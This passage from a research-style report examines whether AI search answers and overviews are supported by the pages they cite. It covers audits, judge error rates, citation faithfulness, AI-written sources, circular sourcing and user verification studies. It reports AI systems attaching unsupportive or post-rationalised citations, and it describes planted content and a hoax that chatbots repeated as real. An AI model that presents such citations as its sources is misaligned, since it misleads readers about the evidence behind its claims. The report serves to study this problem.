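| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports the claim only loosely or by inference | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page contains the claim | 7.0% |

One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another overview said tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket site that none of the cited pages mentioned.

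The 11 per cent figure counts the last three labels as unsupported, and it depends on the counting rules. One "vague" claim was that the 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. The page that gave this time was describing the 2025 ceremony, so the claim should probably fail Rashkin's test. If every vague claim failed, the unsupported share would be about 15 per cent. But the researchers didn't collect pages from sites such as YouTube and Reddit, which many overviews cite. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3 per cent.

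Some of the failures may also be due to the audit rather than to Google. In the climate category, which consisted mostly of weather searches, only 48 per cent of claims had support. The forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages, sometimes days later. But a reader who follows the link after the forecast changes can't confirm the overview either, even if it was accurate when Google produced it.

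Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published to test AI systems. Half of the questions were longer than about 30 words, whereas most of the searches in the other study had two to four words. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

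Xu and colleagues found that health was the best category for AI Overviews, with support for 94.8 per cent of claims, though it contained only 74 overviews. The length and difficulty of the questions explain lower support better than the subject does. Agnoli and colleagues found slightly less support when questions demanded more clinical knowledge. They also mention an evaluation by Oumi, the company that made HallOumi, in which the same judge found support for 67 per cent of statements in AI Overviews, compared with 47 per cent on the HealthBench questions. With the same judge, something about the questions or the date must account for much of that gap.

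The share of claims found to be supported also depends on how much text is scored at once. If a sentence contains three facts and each independently has an 89 per cent chance of being supported, all three will be supported only 70 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues scored facts one at a time, while Agnoli and colleagues scored longer statements, about seven per overview. This could explain much of the difference between their results, but not all of it.

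The two studies also treat missing citations differently. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the claim itself had no link. An overview typically cites eight pages, so a reader might have to open all of them to find the right one. Agnoli and colleagues scored only statements with a citation and reported separately that 4,996 factual statements had none. Citation recall would count those as unsupported. About a third of factual statements would then have support, leaving out those whose cited pages the researchers couldn't fully read. Correcting for the judge's mistakes raises the share to about 40 per cent.

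Google changed the product between the two studies. In May 2026, Budaraju announced changes that included placing links next to the relevant text. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Search Now Shows More Links* reported that Google gave no rollout details for most of the new features, so it isn't clear which the September overviews had. Better placement would help readers find the right page but wouldn't change what the page contains.

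The two percentages therefore measure different things. For a short search on a popular topic, about nine in ten facts appear somewhere in the cited pages. For a long medical question, a reader who opens the page attached to a statement will find support there only slightly more than half the time.

The long reports of deep-research agents give the reader much more to check. If one claim in nine is unsupported, a report with 180 claims contains about 20 unsupported ones. That rate comes from short summaries, and agents may do better or worse. Rao and colleagues tested links from two agents and found that 10.7 per cent were dead and had no archived copy, so at most about 89 per cent could have led a reader to any support. The actual share was probably lower, since a live page can also fail to support the claim.

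### How reliable are automatic judges?

Nobody could check 98,020 claims against their cited pages by hand, so large audits depend on software, which makes mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues had people judge 100 statements that the software HallOumi had also judged. The people found that 67 were supported and 33 were not. HallOumi recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1 per cent) and wrongly passed 3 of the 33 unsupported ones (9.1 per cent).

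These rates allow a correction. If s is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should pass 76.1 per cent of s and 9.1 per cent of the rest. It actually passed 47.1 per cent of all the statements, so:

```
0.471 = 0.761 × s + 0.091 × (1 − s)
s = (0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) ≈ 0.567
```

After correction, therefore, an estimated 56.7 per cent of cited statements had support, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 45.3 to 68.6 per cent. The interval is wide, even though a machine judged 12,175 statements, because the two error rates come from the only 100 verdicts that people checked.

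Grok did better when people checked its verdicts, matching theirs on 98 of 100 claims. But Xu and colleagues had chosen 20 claims with each label, so people reviewed only 20 of the 82,933 that Grok had labelled "clear". They judged one of those 20 verdicts too generous. If 5 per cent of all "clear" claims were unsupported, the headline figure would rise from 11 to about 15 per cent, and a sample of 20 is too small to rule that out. The disputed claim may instead have deserved the label "vague", which would leave the headline figure unchanged.

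Breaking an overview into facts introduces errors before the judging starts. In 100 overviews that people checked, Grok had missed 273 facts, about 17 per cent of the total. If the missed facts were harder to support than the others, the audit would overstate how often the cited pages support the overviews' claims.

A language model used as a judge may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the cited page. For example, it may accept a citation for the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany when the page mentions only Berlin's nightlife. An auditor can test for this by giving the judge true statements along with pages that don't contain them. Human checks of a random sample would also catch this error, as long as the checkers read the page instead of relying on what they know.

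### Does it matter whether the system used the page?

A system may write a statement first and then attach a page that fully supports it. A citation is faithful only if the system drew the statement from the cited page. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page had a causal effect on the statement.

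Suppose a system writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page containing that fact. It may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then picked a page that matched. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same sentence and link in both cases.

To look for it, they asked Command R+ questions that people had typed into Google, and recorded which words in its answers it attributed to which passages. These were usually short phrases such as "Emperor penguin". They then added the phrase, without any supporting facts, to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A model that relied on the supporting facts should not cite the altered passage.

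| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover only the cases, 63 to 70 per cent of the total, in which the model repeated the original phrase in its new answer. The 57 per cent figure measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation. It doesn't measure how many of the model's normal citations were unfaithful, so Wallat and colleagues go further than their experiment when they say that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. A careful reader might also see weak support in a relevant passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin". The low rate for random passages suggests that the model's citations depended on the topic as well as on matching words.

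The experiment used one 2024 model, run in compressed form, so it can't give a rate for current products. It does show that a model can cite a passage because of a matching phrase. A more direct test would be to change the relevant fact in the cited page and check the other condition Wallat and colleagues propose, that the statement should change too or the system should stop relying on that page. In the bridge case, a tester could replace "eastbound" with "westbound" in the agency's report and ask the question again. If the answer still named the eastbound lane and cited the altered report, the citation would be neither supportive nor faithful.

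Agnoli and colleagues found indirect signs of the same problem in AI Overviews. They had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against lists of points written by doctors, and an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others (40.4 per cent of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2 per cent). Google's model may answer largely from memory, with the links added later, or the cited pages may themselves be out of date or out of line with medical consensus. HallOumi's mistakes would also make any real connection look weaker, and the study can't separate these explanations.

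Wallat and colleagues argue that when the stakes are high, citations must be faithful, meaning that the system used the document it cites. In law and medicine, readers may be unable to judge whether a complicated document supports a statement, so they need to know that the system used it. But a system can use a document and still misread it, and knowing that the system used a clinical trial doesn't help a patient much if they can't follow the trial themselves. That patient needs a doctor or a source written for patients.

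A page that supports the claim seems to be enough for a reader who opens it and understands it. The agency's current notice is just as good a reason to avoid the eastbound lane whether the system read it before writing or found it afterwards. People also look up references for facts they already remember, and readers don't usually think less of those references.

This holds only if the search for a reference could have turned out differently. Suppose 20 web pages discuss the bridge. Each page independently has a 0.9 probability of reporting a closure if the bridge is closed, and a 0.05 probability if it is open. A closure report from a page that the system picks without regard to its content is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the bridge is closed by 0.9/0.05, or 18. A reader who started at even odds would then be about 95 per cent confident that the bridge is closed.

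Suppose the system generates the claim that the bridge is closed from memory, then searches for any page that supports it. It will almost certainly find one if the bridge is closed, but it will also find one 64 per cent of the time if the bridge is open, since the chance that all 20 pages are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. Finding such a page therefore multiplies the odds that the bridge is closed by only about 1.6, so a reader who started at even odds should now be about 61 per cent confident. Reading the page more carefully wouldn't help, because it supports the claim equally well in both cases.

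To avoid this trap, a reader needs to know whether the other pages disagreed. A system could report that however it arrived at its answer, so the reader doesn't need faithfulness as such. Faithfulness is more useful to the developer, who has to know whether a false statement came from a page or from the model's memory to fix it. The problem also shrinks when one source has the authority to settle the question, as the agency does when it decides whether the lane is open, even though there may be 20 pages about the bridge.

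## Where the cited pages got their information

Suppose the AI answer about the bridge accurately cites the newspaper article headlined "Crack shuts bridge". Nobody at the newspaper saw the crack or decided to close a lane, so the reader has to trace the article's own sources to reach someone who did.

The article probably credits the highways agency, perhaps without a link. The reader may find the press release on the agency's website, but it gives a press officer's phone number and not the inspector's name. The release summarises a report that the agency may never have published, and no search engine covers the files that hold the inspector's note. Most readers would have to stop at the press release, where they could confirm the closure but not learn how long the crack is. They would have to stop sooner if the newspaper named no source, or if the AI system cited a website that had rewritten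 the newspaper's story.

The source can also be satire. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Overview that named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that had not yet taken place. The overview cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, claimed that Paul had won.

### Which sites AI systems cite

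How far a user can trace a claim depends partly on the kind of site the answer cites. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real Google queries to several systems and found that Wikipedia was the most cited site in every system. A GPT model with web search cited it for 49 per cent of the queries. Wikipedia's rules forbid original research, so its articles are never supposed to be the original source of a claim, but their footnotes can take a reader at least one step closer to that source.

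Several studies compare the sites that AI systems cite with those in ordinary search results. The largest, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), covers six AI systems. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compares four engines with one another.

| Study | Sample | Systems | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 55,936 queries, 2025 | Six AI systems; Google and Bing | 37% of sites appeared only in the AI systems' answers |
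| Grossman and colleagues | 11,500 queries, December 2025 | AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash; Google | Ordinary Google results shared 18% of pages with AI Overviews and 16% with Gemini |
| Huang and colleagues | 11,000 queries | GPT-4o-mini with search and AI Overviews; Google | Google's 100 most frequent sites overlapped 25% with GPT's and 68% with AI Overviews' |
| *Scoring With the Engine* | 528 cited pages, June 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity | 96.4% of pages appeared in only one engine |

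Ordinary search engines also overlap little with each other. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's for 100 queries and found that the two matched even less than Google's results matched those of either AI system. People who used only one search engine were already seeing a small part of what they could have seen.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether AI systems cite worse sites than ordinary search does. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's top result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7 per cent of queries, compared with 40.0 per cent for the first source in AI Overviews and 32.6 per cent for Gemini's. Both AI systems were also less likely to cite government and educational sites. But Huang and colleagues found that GPT took 27.3 per cent of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference sites and only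 0.1 per cent from social media, while 13.4 per cent of Google's ordinary results were social media pages. That GPT model is small and old by now, so the figures are weak evidence about today's ChatGPT, but they do show that the mix of sites depends heavily on the system.

Publishers' decisions also affect which pages get cited. Grossman and colleagues list 21 well-known publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited because they block one of Google's crawlers. If the only newspaper that sent a reporter to the bridge blocks the crawler, Gemini may have to cite someone who rewrote the reporter's story, which adds a step between the answer and the testimony. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

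Some researchers measure concentration by the "effective number" of sites, which is 1 divided by the sum of the sites' squared shares of citations. Suppose a system takes half its citations from one site and 1 per cent from each of 50 others. The sum is 0.5² + 50 × 0.01², or 0.255, so the effective number is about 4 even though the system cites 51 sites. In *Scoring With the Engine*, the effective number ranged from 42.5 for Google to 60.6 for ChatGPT, and each engine's ten most cited sites supplied between 29 and 34 per cent of its citations.

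AI systems cite a few sites often and a great many rarely. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, collected citations to 7,675 sites. The top 25 received 23.8 per cent of all citations, while 59.1 per cent of the sites received just one. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary search was slightly more concentrated than AI search.

A site's name also doesn't always show who made the observation. Allaham and Diakopoulos report that government websites account for a third of the citations to their top 25 sites. Nearly half of the citations to government websites go to PubMed and PubMed Central, where the US government hosts abstracts and papers by researchers who mostly work elsewhere. The information on those pages originally comes from whoever ran the study.

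### Cited pages that an AI system wrote

A cited page may also have been written by another AI system. To find out how often this happens, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 9 per cent of the 2,848 answers had no citations. The rest cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 pages, which they ran through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI system wrote a text. Pangram flagged about 16 per cent of these.

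| Group | Share of cited pages flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |
| Health questions | 16.3% |
| Environment questions | 13.3% |
| Politics questions | 11.1% |

The rates in the table look low compared with the overall 16 per cent because they are shares of roughly all the cited pages, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract. Rates calculated from the paper's counts differ slightly from these for some engines, but never by much more than a percentage point. The environment is described as the worst topic in the paper's text, although health is worst in its figures.

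The detector, Pangram, makes mistakes, mostly by missing AI text. It correctly classified 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts that the researchers had just generated, but missed 31.4 per cent of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share of the cited pages and never flagged a human one, the true figure would be about 23 per cent (16 ÷ 0.686). Both assumptions are shaky. People may have written some of the 105 articles, and a test on 200 human texts can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent. Pangram may also flag a page that a person wrote and then had a chatbot polish.

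*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports a much higher figure for ChatGPT, with 42.7 per cent of its references in June 2026 classed as AI-generated. Most of the questions asked for the best product, place or person, which is what marketers write pages about. Druck and Smith also used a different detector, counted mixed human and AI text as AI-generated, and work for a company that tracks how AI systems answer such prompts. The trend in their data is more informative than the level. For their less commercial questions, the share rose from 20.6 per cent in January to 27.5 per cent in June.

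A page written by AI can still be true, and can still rest on a witness's account. Pangram flagged 44 of the 1,078 PubMed Central pages as AI-written, but a scientist who lets a chatbot write up an experiment has still done the experiment. The agency's press officer could also draft the release with a chatbot and correct it before publication. It is harder to imagine a witness behind biologyinsights.com, where Pangram flagged all 41 cited pages. It also flagged all 28 pages from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and says it isn't perfect. Copilot cited factually.co more than any other AI-written source on politics, and a reader who follows one of those links goes from one AI answer to another.

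That reader might not notice. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no statement that the publisher had used AI.

### How AI text comes to confirm itself

In circular sourcing, an AI system writes a claim, someone publishes it, and a second AI system cites the published page. A reader who sees both texts treats the second as confirmation of the first, although it repeats the claim without adding evidence. Copied newspaper stories often share a phrase or an agency credit that reveals the copying, but an AI system rewords what it reads, so the two texts may look like the work of separate authors.

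*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that ten AI search platforms repeatedly cited the same sites, many of which let anyone with an ordinary account publish. In controlled experiments, material that the researchers posted on such sites appeared in the platforms' citations and answers.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is written by the language model Grok and has cited a conversation with Grok as a source. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, followed a footnote in the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. The footnote supported a sentence about how a food contamination scandal in 1999 had damaged public trust. It led to a conversation in which someone had asked the Grok chatbot to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok's reply included the claim about the scandal but ended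 by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative", a warning that the encyclopedia left out.

This citation would pass a test of support because the cited page contains the claim, which may well be true. But a reader who clicks on the footnote to check Grok's claim finds only another page that Grok wrote.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to Grok conversations, roughly one in 40,000 of Grokipedia's citations. The practice was rare, but it has not disappeared. In the updated version of *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert examined 1,000 Grokipedia articles in September 2026 and found 269 citations to Grokipedia itself, spread over 29 articles, or about one citation in 1,000.

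Other companies' systems now also cite Grokipedia. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reports that GPT-5.2 cited the encyclopedia nine times when the Guardian asked it more than a dozen questions. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content also appears in answers from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A claim from a Grok conversation could now reach a ChatGPT user with a citation to an encyclopedia, though nobody has shown that this happened with the sentence about Verhofstadt.

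People can start such a loop on purpose. In early 2024, a team led by the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström published two blog posts and two fake studies about "bixonimania", a skin condition they had invented. Within weeks, Futurism reports, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing it as real, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies. Following the short trail back to those studies would have exposed the hoax, since the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian Magazine.

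Druck and Smith simulated what happens when a model keeps finding its own writing. In each round, the model answered a question ten times using passages from a pool of web pages. They had it expand one answer into an article, added the article to the pool, and used a search tool to choose the passages for the next round. The share of "best of" questions for which all ten answers named exactly the same things rose from 2 per cent at the start to 77 per cent after 30 rounds. The model's own articles made up a larger share of its citations than of the pool. In a harsher version, its articles replaced all the original pages at once. *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first lists of the best video games and in none of the last ten.

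The simulation shows that a model's answers can come to agree without any new evidence. It left out the new pages people would keep publishing, so real answers would probably converge more slowly. It also left out questions with a single correct answer, so it can't show whether errors spread the same way.

### What signed credentials record

Some of these loops would be easier to spot if pages and pictures carried a reliable record of who made them. The best-known attempt at such a record is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group founded in 2021 whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard attaches "content credentials" to a file. Suppose the bridge inspector photographs the crack with a camera that supports the standard.

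1. The camera writes a list of statements about the photograph, such as when it was taken and on what device.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the image, and adds the hash to the list.
3. It signs the list with a secret digital key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's holder.
4. The press officer crops the photograph in a program that also supports the standard. The program writes and signs a new list, which records the crop and includes the camera's list.
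5. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures, and looks up whether it trusts whoever issued the certificates.

If everything matches, the reader knows whose keys signed the photograph, what edits the software recorded, and that nobody has altered the file since the last signature. This establishes a chain of custody for the image, but the signatures would be just as valid if the inspector had photographed a scratch, or a crack in a different bridge. The certificate may also name the camera's manufacturer rather than the inspector, in which case it doesn't identify who took the picture.

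Missing credentials prove very little. Most cameras and programs have never added any, and many websites remove them when someone uploads a picture.

The standard is of limited use for ordinary text. It began with pictures, video and audio, and it also covers PDF files, so the agency could sign its report. Newer versions support plain text by hiding the record in invisible characters. But few web pages carry such a record, and a photograph's signature doesn't cover the article around it. Even if the newspaper signed its article, the signature would cover only the exact words. An AI answer that reworded them would need its own signature, from a company willing to state which pages the system had used. For now, content credentials would do little about the AI-written pages in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, which are nearly all unsigned text as far as a reader can tell.

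### Dead links and changed pages

A trail can also break because a page is gone. Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't extract text from 27 per cent of the pages in their audit, and some of these were inaccessible or had been taken down. The share of dead links must be lower, since the 27 per cent also includes PDFs, images and videos that a reader could have opened. Rao and colleagues found a figure of 4.8 per cent for AI systems with search, but this understates the share of dead links because it leaves out dead pages with archived copies.

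A changed page is harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose the newspaper corrects its headline on 7 March to "Crack shuts part of bridge", but the AI system uses a copy stored the day before. A reader who follows the link on 20 April finds a page that contradicts the answer, and can't tell whether the system misreported the article or the article changed. Weather forecasts caused the same problem on a larger scale in Xu and colleagues' audit. A company could remove the doubt by keeping a dated copy of every page its system cites, though publishers might object to the copying.

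Asking the question again does not reliably recover a lost source. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same place and on the same type of device. On average, 78 per cent of the pages in Google's ordinary results appeared both times, compared with 66 per cent for AI Overviews. For Gemini, where they simply repeated each query, the figure was 46 per cent. A haulier who might later have to explain why a lorry crossed the bridge should save the agency's notice itself, with the date.

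## Whether people check AI answers less than search results

Even a complete trail of sources is useless if nobody follows it, and many people suspect that AI answers have made readers less likely to look at sources. This is hard to test because researchers mostly count clicks, and a click on a search result means something different from a click on a source under an AI answer.

A click on a source doesn't always mean that the reader checked a claim. Suppose two drivers want to know whether the bridge is open. The first opens a newspaper article from an ordinary list of links and reads that the bridge is shut. The second reads the same thing in an AI answer and closes the browser without clicking anything. The first driver clicked to get an answer and took the newspaper's word for it, much as the second took the AI system's. Neither verified the claim by comparing it with other evidence.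 A third driver, who reads the AI answer and then opens the agency's notice, also clicks once but has checked the answer.

If AI answers made every driver behave like the second instead of the first, clicks would drop to zero but the amount of verification would stay the same. Fewer clicks therefore mean that people inspect sources less, but not necessarily that they verify less.

Other ways of measuring verification can mislead too.

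| What researchers record | Why it may overstate verification | Why it may understate verification |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on search results | The click may be how the reader gets the answer | The reader may compare the short extracts without clicking |
| Clicks on an AI answer's sources | The reader may only want more detail | The reader may check somewhere else |
| Replies that question a chatbot | The reader may only be asking the same system again | The reader may check without telling the chatbot |
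| Survey answers | People may describe what they think they should do | People may forget quick checks |
| Whether people reject wrong answers | They may reject an answer on a hunch | They may check carefully and find a misleading page |

### What happens when AI Overviews disappear

The best evidence on clicks comes from a randomised experiment that Agarwal and Sen (2026) describe in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited people in the United States who mainly used Google and the Chrome browser, and 1,065 of them installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks. Google worked as usual for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95 per cent of people in the first two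 groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

Google produced an overview for about 42 per cent of searches in the first two groups. The extension detected when an overview would have appeared for someone in the second group, so Agarwal and Sen could compare similar searches.

| | Overviews left in place | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
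| Searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no outside click | 50% | 47% |

An outside click is a click on a link to another website, excluding advertisements. The searches that didn't trigger an overview act as a placebo test, because the extension had nothing to remove from them. The two groups should have behaved alike in those searches, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. The overviews themselves therefore very likely caused the difference in the other searches.

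Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Hiding those raised outside clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Overviews further down made no difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of question. People with overviews didn't search more often, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. The effect was stronger among people over 37 and among those who felt comfortable using AI tools.

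After the two weeks, the groups were equally satisfied with Google and found it equally easy to get information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors away from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. But satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people ended up with true beliefs, because someone who never finds out that an answer was wrong has no reason to be dissatisfied.

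People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, making 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google users across all their searches. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many participants in this group dropped out or installed another extension to get around AI Mode. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than the average person would.

The experiment shows that AI Overviews lead people to open fewer sources, but its figures can also be used to estimate roughly how many searches could have included a check of the answer. Of every 100 searches that would trigger an overview, 46 led to at least one outside click when the overview was hidden. Those 46 searches produced 61 clicks, 15 more than one each. If people used their first click to get the answer, at most 15 searches included a click on a second page to compare it with. When the overview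 was shown, 28 searches led to an outside click, and any of those clicks could have been a check on the overview, because the reader already had an answer on the screen.

So although outside clicks fell by 38 per cent, the maximum number of searches in which a click could have verified an answer rose from 15 to 28. The real numbers are surely lower. In many of the 28, the searcher may have ignored the overview or wanted more detail. A searcher who found the answer in a short extract may have used a first click to check it. We can't tell from the fall in clicks whether verification fell, rose or stayed the same.

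### How often people open the cited sources

Clicks on the sources cited in an AI answer are better evidence of checking than clicks in general, because the reader already has the answer. Such clicks seem to be rare on Google. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software on their devices. The study, for the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, covered their browsing in March 2025. They visited Google results pages 91,121 times that month, and about 18 per cent of their searches produced an AI Overview.

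| Next action | Pages with an overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | about 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

This study was observational, and Google shows overviews more often for longer searches and for questions. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for these features and for each person's habits, and the differences in clicking and leaving remained. But Google may also show overviews more often for questions that need less reading, and the researchers do not claim that overviews caused the differences.

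The 1 per cent figure is probably too low. The researchers saved the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and compared the next page each person visited with the first three links in the saved overview. They would have missed a click on a fourth source, or on one that Google had since replaced. These missed clicks may also help explain why Agarwal and Sen recorded much more clicking overall. But even at five times that rate, people would have left the sources unopened on 95 per cent of visits. Both studies came before Google announced changes to its links in May 2026, and those changes may have affected the rate.

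People clicked on sources far more often in an experiment at the Washington Post, a US newspaper. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed searches that 37,561 readers made on the newspaper's website in October and November 2024. One group saw ordinary results, and the other saw the same results below an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. In the AI group, the share of searches leading to a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower, but the share leading to a click on a cited article was 14 points higher. In both groups, readers left the website after about 21 per cent of searches.

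People probably visit a newspaper's website to read articles, whereas many use Google to settle a question quickly. The AI group also searched 29 per cent more often and read fewer articles per search but slightly more overall, so AI answers don't always reduce reading. Lee and colleagues caution that people may click on a source for more detail rather than to verify the answer, and that not clicking may mean they were satisfied or had lost interest. Every source came from the same newspaper, so opening a cited article could reveal a bad summary but not a mistake by the paper's reporters.

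### What people say they do

Most people who use AI say they check its output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. They received 890 usable answers to an open question about whether, why and how people check AI output. Of these respondents, 75 per cent said they check at least sometimes, including 13 per cent who said they always do, and 24 per cent said they check rarely or never.

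Some of this checking was for grammar, tone or whether the system had understood the request, rather than for truth. Only 25 per cent described comparing the output with other sources, such as search engines, websites or knowledgeable people. Reasons for checking included having seen AI make mistakes and the embarrassment an error would cause at work. Those who didn't check said they trusted the system, their questions were unimportant, or checking defeated the purpose. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

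The survey and the Pew figure could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. The survey counted people, whereas Pew counted visits, and someone who checks one answer in fifty can honestly say they check sometimes. Pew would also have recorded someone who checks by typing a new search as continuing to search, not as opening a cited source. Survey respondents may also exaggerate how careful they are.

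In the survey, 11 per cent said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when the errors are hard to notice. For example, most drivers would not suspect the answer "The bridge is closed because of a crack", even if the lane had reopened.

### What people type after reading an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from two large sets of conversations. A language model classified 368,644 of these messages as responses to a checkable claim or a recommendation. In 28.7 per cent of those responses, users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

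The answers seldom gave users anything to check. Although 31.9 per cent appealed to an authority, such as research or experts, only 1.33 per cent included a web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Biswas and Lin found these appeals by searching for set phrases, and a small manual check suggested that only about two-thirds of the matches were actual appeals to authority, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. The records may also leave out links that users could see. Perplexity is designed to cite web pages, yet only 0.5 per cent of its answers in the collection contained a written web address.

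The 28.7 per cent leaves out everyone who read an answer and never replied, which may be one reason it is so much higher than Pew's 1 per cent. People who publish their conversations or agree to share them with researchers may also be unusual. Messages such as "Are you sure?" count as checking, although the reply comes from the same system. On the other hand, someone who looked at the bridge agency's website and then continued the conversation without mentioning it would count as having accepted the answer. Search has no matching figure, since people can't reply to a list of links.

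Much of the questioning occurred in certain conversations. In those with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned at least about 71 per cent of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. Someone who questioned one answer was more likely to question the next, but Biswas and Lin attribute most of this to differences between conversations rather than to one doubt leading to another.

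### What happens when the AI is wrong

In a laboratory study, Ouyang and Narechania gave 12 undergraduates a reason to check references by asking them to judge whether answers from nine AI systems were accurate. The students were not told to use the references, and they rarely did. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 per cent for hovering over references and 12 per cent for clicking on them. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems, and was high even for some with less accurate references.

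That result is striking because the students had been asked to judge accuracy, but 12 students are too few for precise rates. Some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, may also have been easy to judge without a source. The study had no group using ordinary search.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, compared AI answers with search results directly. In spring 2023 they asked 90 people to choose cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave each person either an ordinary search engine or a tool that answered in prose using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

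On the first four choices, the AI group was right 95 per cent of the time and the search group 92 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group took about half as long. For the fifth choice, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the AI tool often got wrong by giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down. The search group chose correctly 93 per cent of the time, but the AI group's rate fell to 47 per cent.

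Nobody in the AI group who received a wrong answer asked again about the car or the measurement. Those in the group who chose correctly had phrased the question differently or split it into parts, so they never saw the wrong figure. At the end, the AI and search groups rated their tools equally reliable.

This is good evidence that people can accept errors from an AI tool that they would have avoided with a search engine, but weaker evidence that searchers verify more. The search group opened pages to find the measurements, and the pages they used evidently had the right ones. The researchers had also chosen a question that the AI tool tended to get wrong, but none on which search results were misleading. The AI tool also offered no sources to open, unlike today's retrieval-based systems.

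In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether a visible warning would change this behaviour. They gave 120 people an AI tool based on an even older model, GPT-3. For some participants, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50 per cent or less. For another group, it also highlighted the more probable numbers in green.

| Highlighting | Correct on the difficult choice |
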